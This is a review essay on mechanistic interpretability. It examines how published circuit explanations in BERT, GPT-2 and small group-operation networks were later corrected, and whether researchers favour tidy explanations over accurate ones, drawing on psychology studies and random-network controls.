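Causal scrubbing remains well known. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents it as a generalised form of ablation that starts from a hypothesis about a circuit, and *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes it as a way to check whether a proposed structure is enough to explain a behaviour. But recent work suggests that its ideas are more widely used than the full procedure. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. Researchers can use resampling without writing down an interpretation graph.

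Some researchers also use the name "causal scrubbing" for a simpler test. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) studies networks that decode speech from brain activity while people speak aloud, mime or imagine speaking. Its version of causal scrubbing keeps a small region of activations, such as 16 channels, from one example and replaces the rest with activations from another example chosen at random. This tests whether the region contains enough information to carry over between kinds of speech, but not whether a step-by-step account of what the region computes is correct.

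No single method has replaced causal scrubbing. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs AI agents to test their explanations with at least one causal intervention, such as ablation, activation patching or an interchange intervention. These are easier to set up because they don't require a complete hypothesis about the network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with raising the standard of evidence, then tests explanations of transformers trained on data from a random process that the experimenters specified exactly. They can therefore compare a proposed explanation with that process, as well as with results from an untrained transformer. However, knowing the process doesn't tell them how the trained network computes its predictions.

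## Which published explanations had to be corrected?

Researchers have had to correct several explanations that looked sound when published, including the four below. We chose these four because part of each was wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often explanations fail. But in each case we can see why people found the explanation convincing and which test exposed the fault.

### Neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset

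BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. A common way to label a neuron in such a model is to run many sentences through the model and read the ones that activate the neuron most. If those sentences have something in common, the neuron presumably detects it.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT's last layer. Among about 164,000 questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton and "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. The subject is so narrow that chance seems an unlikely explanation, and a researcher who stopped there could have labeled the neuron "song meanings". But when the same model read passages from Wikipedia, the neuron's top sentences began with dates and described historical events. Its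 top sentences from online novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

To check whether neuron 221 was unusual, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Some of the top sentences came from random directions, which are randomly weighted combinations of neurons, instead of from individual neurons.

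| Source of the ten sentences | Number examined | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The result for random directions is more damaging, because training gave those combinations of neurons no particular function, yet the sentences that activated them most looked just as meaningful as those for individual neurons.

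Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so a different cluster of sentences lies furthest along the direction in each dataset. Some meaning does carry over between datasets. Within each dataset, between 23 and 30 per cent of the neuron-word pairs they tested showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7 per cent did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

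The song label may have been correct for the inputs tested and wrong only when applied more broadly. The results for random directions suggest that it may also have been wrong about what the neuron computes, since almost any direction would have produced some label on the Quora questions. Either way, the correction overturned the label. The evidence comes from one model and mostly from one layer, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same problem.

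Researchers still label parts of models from their top examples. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the signals that pass between attention heads, then checked whether each description fitted the top examples better than random ones. By this standard, 63 per cent of the signals they examined in GPT-2 small were interpretable. The check is useful, but it would not have caught the mistake about neuron 221, because the song label fits the top Quora questions far better than random ones. Catching that mistake requires a second dataset or a comparison with random directions.

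The BERT result is a reason to distrust this way of labelling neurons, but it doesn't show that neurons are the wrong units to study. Arora and colleagues found 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama by measuring their effect on the output.

### A patch that opened an unused pathway

In the IOI circuit, the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers mostly carries the position of the repeated name. To find exactly where the network represents that position, one can use distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses optimisation to find a direction that changes the model's answer in the intended way when patched. Patching along a direction changes only the activation's component in that direction.

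In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) ran DAS on the hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. Patching along the direction they found removed an average of 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, and the direction worked on names, places and sentence templates not used in the search. A researcher could easily have concluded that this MLP carries the position signal.

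Yet patching the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference instead of weakening it. Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network to show how patching one direction can have an effect that patching the whole activation does not. The network takes a number and returns the same number. Units 1 and 3 each copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect on it. The table shows the effect of patching values from a run on the number 5 into a run on the number 1.

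| What the researcher patches | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| An equal mix of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the patch sets the sum of units 1 and 2 to 5, as in the run on 5, but leaves their difference at 1, as in the run on 1. The units must therefore be 3 and 2. Unit 2, which is never active in normal use, now adds 4 to the output, so the answer is exactly what it would be for an input of 5. Neither unit contributes to the answer when the network runs normally, because unit 1 has no effect on the output and unit 2 stays inactive. The patch changes the answer by using the variation in unit 1 to activate unit 2.

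An MLP allows many such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that could not affect the output and patched again. They ran the same checks on a direction in the residual stream, where they defined influence by what the name movers can read.

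| Fall in the preference for the right name | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the part that has no influence | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A figure above 100 per cent means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, but most of the MLP direction's effect depends on the part of it that has no influence of its own. In another experiment, replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which cannot have learned to carry the position of a name, yielded a direction with an even stronger effect.

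The original explanation identified the wrong component. The correction overturned the claim about the MLP but supported the wider account of the circuit, because a single direction in the residual stream does seem to carry the position signal.

### What a successful edit shows

Being able to change a fact by editing one layer of a model doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer. A method called ROME makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Other researchers found that ROME also works on layers where the fact supposedly isn't stored.

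Makelov and colleagues found that they could closely approximate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by changing activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction with no influence on the layer's output, the edit success score fell below 0.001 out of 1. The edits can therefore work by opening a pathway that the model did not use before, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. This is no objection to ROME as an editing tool, because editing is meant to change the model.

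### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later parts of the network ignore, so a good explanation may well involve such directions.

The reply's main argument is that the test used on the MLP also rejects unit 3 of the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part of unit 3's direction that has no influence and patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8. By our calculation, this figure depends on whether one rescales the shortened direction to its full length before patching. According to the reply, Makelov and colleagues did rescale, and rescaling would make the illusion look even larger, but we find that it brings the output back up to 5.

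But rescaling does not fix the test here, because the misleading mix of units 1 and 2 then also gives 5. Without rescaling, the mix gives 2.6 and does better than unit 3. The test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in a network whose output is a single number. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since choosing different coordinates for the hidden layer would make the mix look like the direction that really carries the signal. This weakness affects the evidence from GPT-2 small less, because the MLP has 768 outputs and the architecture fixes its boundaries.

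Wu, Geiger and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Comparable figures in their own work on another model were around 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component rarely changes an answer by itself, but that three with effects of this size would do so together. The effect is certainly weak evidence for a position signal in the MLP, but that doesn't explain why there is any effect when patching the whole layer has none.

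The MLP may contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that their experiments do not rule this out. They consider it unlikely, because similar directions should exist in every MLP between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all of those layers were involved. The experiment with random weights seems to us the best evidence for their view.

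The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The conference version adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The practical advice is to search in the residual stream and to use other evidence to confirm what a direction does. In 2026, Franco and colleagues cited the problem among the documented weaknesses of patching, and their own method does not use patching.

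### Two accounts of the same small networks

The third case concerns networks that learn to combine operations. The main example uses the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which mathematicians call the group S5. The network receives two rearrangements and must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. It has one hidden layer, and there are only 14,400 possible input pairs.

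In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and picks the answer that matches the product. They supported this with four lines of evidence. Mathematicians also use matrices to study groups, and the account includes the well-known Fourier method for modular addition as a special case.

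*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) studied the same task and architecture but described a process of elimination. In its account, each neuron is tied to a block of rearrangements, such as all those that move object A to place 4. The neuron is inactive if the right answer is in its block. Otherwise it can activate and raise the scores of answers outside the block. The paper's interventions on the network gave results consistent with this account.

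Both accounts were coherent and based on real regularities in the neurons. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that neither explained how the neurons work together. Their fuller account is a formula, and its simplest case for S5 works roughly as follows.

Each of the five places is assigned a different number. There are 25 neurons, one for each combination of an object and a final place. The neuron for object A and place 4 takes the number of the place whose contents the second rearrangement moves to place 4, and subtracts the number of the place where the first rearrangement puts A. If A ends up in place 4, these are the same place, so the difference is zero and the neuron does not activate. If the difference is positive, the neuron lowers the score of every answer that puts A in place 4.

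The right answer never loses points in this scheme, but a wrong answer always does, because its five differences add up to zero without all being zero, so at least one must be positive. The network runs several circuits of this kind and adds their results.

The weights from one input to a neuron have this structure exactly when both earlier observations hold, so each research group had found something true. The new account also broadened the explanation, in Thagard's sense, by solving a puzzle in the earlier results: why networks learn one kind of matrix far more often than another of the same size. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues showed that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and at least 100 for the rare one.

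### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also tested each account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it shows which calculations can be skipped.

The proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
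2. Calculate the idealised network's margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs where the margin is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

For example, suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network. If the real network scores the right answer at most 3 points lower and any wrong answer at most 4 points higher, the right answer still leads by at least 3 points. The new account implies that the margin is the same for every pair, so the second step needs only one run of the idealised network.

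A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because it would lead to an idealised network unlike the real one, and the possible difference between the two would be too large for the proof to guarantee much. A faithfulness score, unlike this test, can be high for the wrong reasons.

The table shows the results for 100 networks trained on S5.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
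|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Matrix account | No useful guarantee | – |
| Elimination account | 0% | – |
| Fuller account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Fuller account, the 55 networks without a known mismatch | 91.7% | – |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for most of the others. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues inspected the failed proofs and found that their explanation was incomplete, because 45 networks did not fit it. In some of these, the numbers assigned to the places differed between neurons in the same circuit, and in others, some of the required neurons were missing.

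A guarantee of 0 per cent does not show that an explanation is false. The elimination account leaves many details unspecified, and the proof must assume the worst case for each. Turning an informal explanation into a proof also involves choices, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic.

They also ran Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the elimination account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have counted against the account, the original results were only weak evidence for it.

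The earlier accounts identified the right neurons but were not precise enough about what those neurons compute together, so this case is closest to an error about what the parts compute. The correction mainly completed these accounts rather than overturning them. When it was published, the fuller account applied to only about half of the networks. In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues cited the original work, by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, for finding patterns that recur across networks. That finding does not depend on the disputed mechanism.

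This kind of proof is hard to extend to language models, because nobody can list all their inputs, and the right answer is rarely defined as exactly as it is for combining rearrangements.

### The IOI circuit at its worst

The IOI circuit's faithfulness score is an average, so in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for individual sentences on which the circuit fails badly. They paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 others that supplied the substitute activations, for a total of a million pairs. All the sentences came from ordinary IOI templates, and none were designed to confuse the model.

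They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. If the model is certain of the next word, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of about 55 per cent, and a divergence of 5.15 means about 0.6 per cent.

| Choice of substitute sentence | Average divergence | 99.9th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same object and place as the original | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
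| Any object and place | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |

Much of the large difference in the second row may have little to do with choosing between names. In several of the worst cases, the circuit's first choice was "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the substitutes can be chosen freely because the recipe of finding, suppressing and copying names does not depend on the object or place. Using freely chosen substitutes is a fair test of the claim that the circuit alone produces the model's predictions, but a harsh test of an explanation of how the model chooses between two names.

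The first row is more informative because it uses the original kind of substitute. The average is low, but the worst case is more than 15 standard deviations above it. In one sentence, Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house, and Jacob then gave a necklace to someone. The model predicted "Stephen", but the circuit's output strongly favored "Jacob". In all ten worst examples that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for this test, the circuit chose the repeated name, which the recipe is supposed to prevent.

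Many of the worst sentences involved a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suggested that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The largest divergences did vary with the object, but the dataset has only eight objects, and basketballs also appear among the worst cases. Without a mechanism, the romantic explanation could also be coherent but wrong, and it needs testing.

The Greater-Than circuit did better. Its worst divergence with matched substitutes was only 0.60. But it had failed all three of the strict tests by Shi and colleagues, so a circuit can do well on one demanding test and badly on others.

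These failures suggest that the IOI circuit is missing parts. So does a later finding by Zhang and colleagues that the circuit fails to reproduce most of the model's errors.

### One IOI circuit or several?

Wang and colleagues described one circuit for all IOI sentences, but Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each sentence. Their method starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each head involved, it ranks the signals from earlier components by how much they contribute to where the head attends, then removes them one by one until the head no longer attends there. It then repeats the process for the components that sent those signals. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for a single sentence has about 85 nodes and 154 connections on average.

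Circuits were compared across 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second. The wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many smaller groups that depended on the wording instead.

Head 9.9, one of the name movers, appears in both groups for GPT-2 small but receives very different signals in each. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". This mechanism cannot work when the correct name comes first, and the circuit then relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

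We think part of this result agrees with the original explanation. The signal to the name movers mostly carries a position, so it should change when the names swap places. But the result also gives new evidence that the network may compute the position differently for the two orders, which the original explanation's single recipe leaves out.

The evidence for two mechanisms is still incomplete. A language model wrote and judged the descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call these interpretations suggestive. Their method also does not trace what causes the MLPs to produce a signal. Different circuits can do the same job, so Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that researchers should test each circuit on the other's inputs before concluding that the mechanisms differ. Franco and colleagues show that the same head receives different signals, which is more than a difference in connections.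 Testing whether the signals are interchangeable would provide stronger evidence.

So far, these corrections have narrowed the IOI explanation without overturning it. The name movers still copy names, and the position signal still matters. But the explanation left out parts of the mechanism, and its single list of heads and single procedure don't fully account for every sentence of this kind.

### Why some explanations survived correction

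The two explanations that researchers overturned each made a single claim, about what one neuron means or where one signal is, so little was left once that claim failed. The accounts of the group networks and the IOI circuit made many claims, so researchers could drop some and keep the rest. A detailed explanation is therefore easier to repair, but also easier to defend for too long, because its supporters can treat each new failure as a missing detail.

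Researchers found the faults in these four explanations by using new data, comparing a result with random directions or weights, attempting a proof, or looking at the worst cases instead of the average. None of the explanations failed because its parts contradicted one another. Most published circuits have received far less scrutiny than IOI, so the lack of a published correction is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

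## Do researchers favour tidy explanations over accurate ones?

A tidy explanation has a few parts that fit together, each with a clear function. The suspicion that researchers prefer tidy explanations to accurate ones combines three claims with different levels of support. There is mixed evidence that people in general like tidy explanations, strong evidence that at least several of the field's common methods produce them even where there is nothing to find, and weak evidence that interpretability researchers accept false explanations because they are tidy. If the methods are at fault, they could fill the literature with tidy, false explanations even if every researcher cared only about accuracy, and better controls would help more than warnings about bias.

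### What people find satisfying

People tend to think they understand mechanisms better than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, after experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants first rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in expert adults.

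Part of the cause may be that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who can reliably change a model's answer may feel that they know how the model computes it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that the illusion of understanding may grow as explanations become easier to get from outside sources, including AI, because people can mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. This could apply to interpretability, where language models now write many of the descriptions of what a network's parts do.

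But these experiments measure overconfidence, not a preference for one explanation over another. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested what people prefer by adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which does nothing more to explain it.

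The three experiments involved 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students, but not among experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when the irrelevant neuroscience was added.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports two further studies. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2.

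| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the neuroscience made the good explanation less satisfying and hardly changed the rating of the bad one. But the students rated only one of the original 18 findings, and the results varied a lot from year to year.

The second study was online and used all 18 findings. Its 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Good explanations again scored higher than bad ones, but by a surprisingly small margin. Neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and Väth and colleagues found no clear sign that this depended on whether the explanation was good. They had hoped for 1,000 participants, so the study may have missed smaller effects. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800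 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that two reviews and several other studies failed to replicate a related finding, that pictures of brains make explanations more convincing.

The experts in these studies could tell that the neuroscience was irrelevant because they already knew the subject. Expertise may protect interpretability researchers less, because nobody knows the right explanation for most language models.

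None of this shows that people prefer tidy explanations. Adding a sentence about the frontal lobe made an explanation longer and less tidy, and some participants still liked it better. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that added an empty label for the thing explained. The preference for labels is a concern in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers give components names such as "name movers". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, cite evidence that people prefer explanations that include causal mechanisms. So people's satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, but mechanism and detail seem to satisfy them at least as much as simplicity does. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues that psychologists favour explanations that are too simple because a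 simple account produces a feeling of understanding, but it does not test this with an experiment on psychologists.

### A chip that engineers already understand

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what standard neuroscience methods would reveal about the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand at every level. The chip was used in early home computers such as the Apple I, and a simulation reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated starting up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

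Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time, which is a form of ablation. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher might have wrongly concluded that one of these transistors was specific to Donkey Kong. Other methods gave similarly misleading results.

| Method | Apparent finding | What engineers know |
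|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors are specific to one game | Transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that any program can use |
| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors are strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five transistors shown as examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Group transistors by their connections | There are several types of transistor | There is one physical type, used in different ways |
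| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | Two parts of the decoder communicate during Donkey Kong | The two parts work independently |
| Summarise all activity as six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its read–write signal | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Some findings were correct. For example, the prediction method showed that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. Without the engineers' knowledge, nobody could have told the true findings from the false ones, because they all looked like ordinary results about brains.

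The study is less damaging to interpretability than it might seem. Of these methods, only ablation is central to work on circuits. Loading a video game also uses much of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers usually do choose narrow tasks, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Yavuz's "capital city neurons" showed that removing a part can damage a task that the part is not specialised for. The experiment also can't show what the methods would produce if there were no mechanism to find, because the chip has one.

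### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random parameters comes closer to an empty case, because it has learned nothing from training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used such networks to check sparse autoencoders, a popular tool. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a much larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept. There are often tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model describe them and score the descriptions.

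Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random parameters, including the models before any training. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each feature from text that activated it. They then gave the language model passages with certain words marked, and had it use the description to predict whether those words were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave a word a new random representation each time it appeared.

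The descriptions of features in random networks may well be true. If a random network represents the word "bank" the same way each time it appears in the input, a feature can pick it out, and the description "responds to the word bank" will be accurate. But an accurate description does not establish that training created the feature or that the model computes anything interesting with it. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores had missed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random models they stayed specific to one word or a few.

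They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. The scores separated trained models from random ones better when the models were small, and they cite earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders did much better on trained models than on random ones, including one on chess-playing models. C. I. Lewis's argument about witnesses applies to their result on high average scores, because a score that is equally likely with and without training is no evidence that training produced the features.

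*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many results of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 200 unrelated quantities against a threshold that chance alone meets 5 per cent of the time, about ten will look like discoveries.

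The paper repeats the joke with a random version of BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several summaries of the network's activations correlated with whether a review was favourable, though according to the paper these correlations would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and that result is harder to dismiss. The words in a review carry information about its sentiment, and some of that information probably survives a pass through a random network. If so, the probe detects information that is present, but a researcher would be wrong to say that the network works out the sentiment.

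Several other methods have produced similar results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model's output and can look just as plausible for a model with randomised parameters. Sutter and colleagues fitted an algorithm for IOI to untrained networks, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found apparent meanings for random directions in BERT. Faithfulness scores are less prone to this problem, because a random language model cannot do the task and so has no performance for a circuit to recover.

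The obvious remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If the trained network were no different from 20 such copies, it would beat all of them by luck about one time in 21. Researchers can also test narrower claims by randomising one part of the network or shuffling the labels in the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such comparisons a low bar, which seems right. For example, the false claim that a network recognises multiples of nine by dividing would fit the trained network much better than a random one, because the trained network does keep track of something equivalent to the remainder.

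### The case against researchers

An experiment like Weisberg's could test whether researchers accept false explanations because they are tidy. Interpretability researchers would read accurate and inaccurate explanations of networks with known mechanisms, each in a tidy and an untidy version with equally good evidence. If they accepted more of the inaccurate explanations in tidy form, the charge that they favour tidiness over accuracy would be fair. None of the critics and defenders discussed below ran such an experiment, so their evidence is indirect.

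Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make this charge in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They describe the field as attractive to "researchers with neat aesthetic tastes", and suggest that mathematically inclined people are drawn to the ideal of a complete, mechanistic account. They offer no data on researchers' tastes. Even if they are right about who joins the field, people who like neat explanations can still reject the ones that fail a test.

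Their argument about size is more substantial. The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can work comfortably with about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph captured what the model does, they argue, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. Any short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to omit the unusual cases where no simple rule works, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

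This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but it is weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour, since a behaviour such as choosing between two names is a tiny part of what GPT-2 small does. Even then, Hendrycks and Hiscott have a point about unusual cases, because the IOI circuit failed to reproduce most of the network's errors.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. One is feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a neuron. Some published images were striking, but they say that unselected ones are often hard to interpret. Another example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out a task, but these did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

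Their list has the same weakness as a page of selected images, because they chose the examples to make a case. It shows that researchers published explanations that were too simple, but not how often or why. Hendrycks also has some stake in the argument, because he has worked on representation engineering, the alternative the article recommends.

Tidy explanations could survive because outside checks are weak, even if no researcher preferred them. When researchers claim that a new model is better at programming, others can test it on a benchmark. Researchers have no comparable score for whether someone has understood a network. Benchmarks with known mechanisms help, but to be sure which algorithm a model learned, researchers have to force it to learn a particular one, and it may then no longer resemble an ordinary model.

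Some mistakes in mechanistic interpretability may come from not knowing the earlier literature rather than from a preference for tidiness. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe work from 2018 and 2019 in which badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers who studied language models responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Yet in 2025 Heap and colleagues were still recommending that researchers routinely use random networks as controls. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that mechanistic interpretability developed in a separate community, which reinvented older methods and repeated older debates.

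### What researchers say to one another

Researchers have openly acknowledged how little some tidy explanations account for. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue, one participant said that induction heads do not exist, meaning that no head is well explained by the claim that it does induction. The participants roughly guessed that replacing so-called induction heads with a strict induction rule would preserve 10 to 20 per cent of their contribution. When they discussed a neuron that responds to French text, one objected that a model has several such neurons and they can't all be doing the same thing, so the label "French neuron" probably misses what makes each of them useful.

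They disagreed mainly over how complete an explanation has to be. One side thought that an explanation of an advanced model might have to account for about 99 per cent of its performance. By their rough estimate, losing 2 per cent of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation of 90 per cent could therefore describe only what the two models have in common, and miss whatever made the stronger one more dangerous. The other side replied that explaining an important part of a model can be useful, and that some of the lost performance may come from the ablations rather than from errors in the explanation. Neither side defended an incomplete explanation for its elegance.

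Members of the field also built many of the tests that exposed its errors. Chan and colleagues tested their own account of the parenthesis checker with causal scrubbing and reported that the detailed version did badly. Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda worked on the matrix account of group operations, which turned out to be incomplete. Chughtai later co-wrote the paper that showed how much faithfulness scores depend on the method, and Nanda co-wrote the one on misleading patches. These cases are good evidence that some leading researchers will give up a tidy explanation, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole, since people who publish corrections are probably more careful than average.

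Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, defends scientists more generally, arguing that every scientific explanation is incomplete, so incompleteness alone does not show that scientists are under an illusion. Heck also argues that scientists who try to falsify their explanations stay aware of what they don't know, and recommends formal models and registering predictions in advance. This defence works only for fields where researchers seriously try to falsify their explanations, and in interpretability few circuits besides IOI have had many such tests.

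### When simplicity is a good reason

Preferring a simple explanation is not always a bias. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to list "explanatory virtues", which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth.

| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the existing data probable |
| Fruitfulness | It also makes new data probable, including data from outside the original problem |
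| Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | It mentions few things, or takes little information to state |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for several observations together better than its account of each one would suggest |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes would make it worse |

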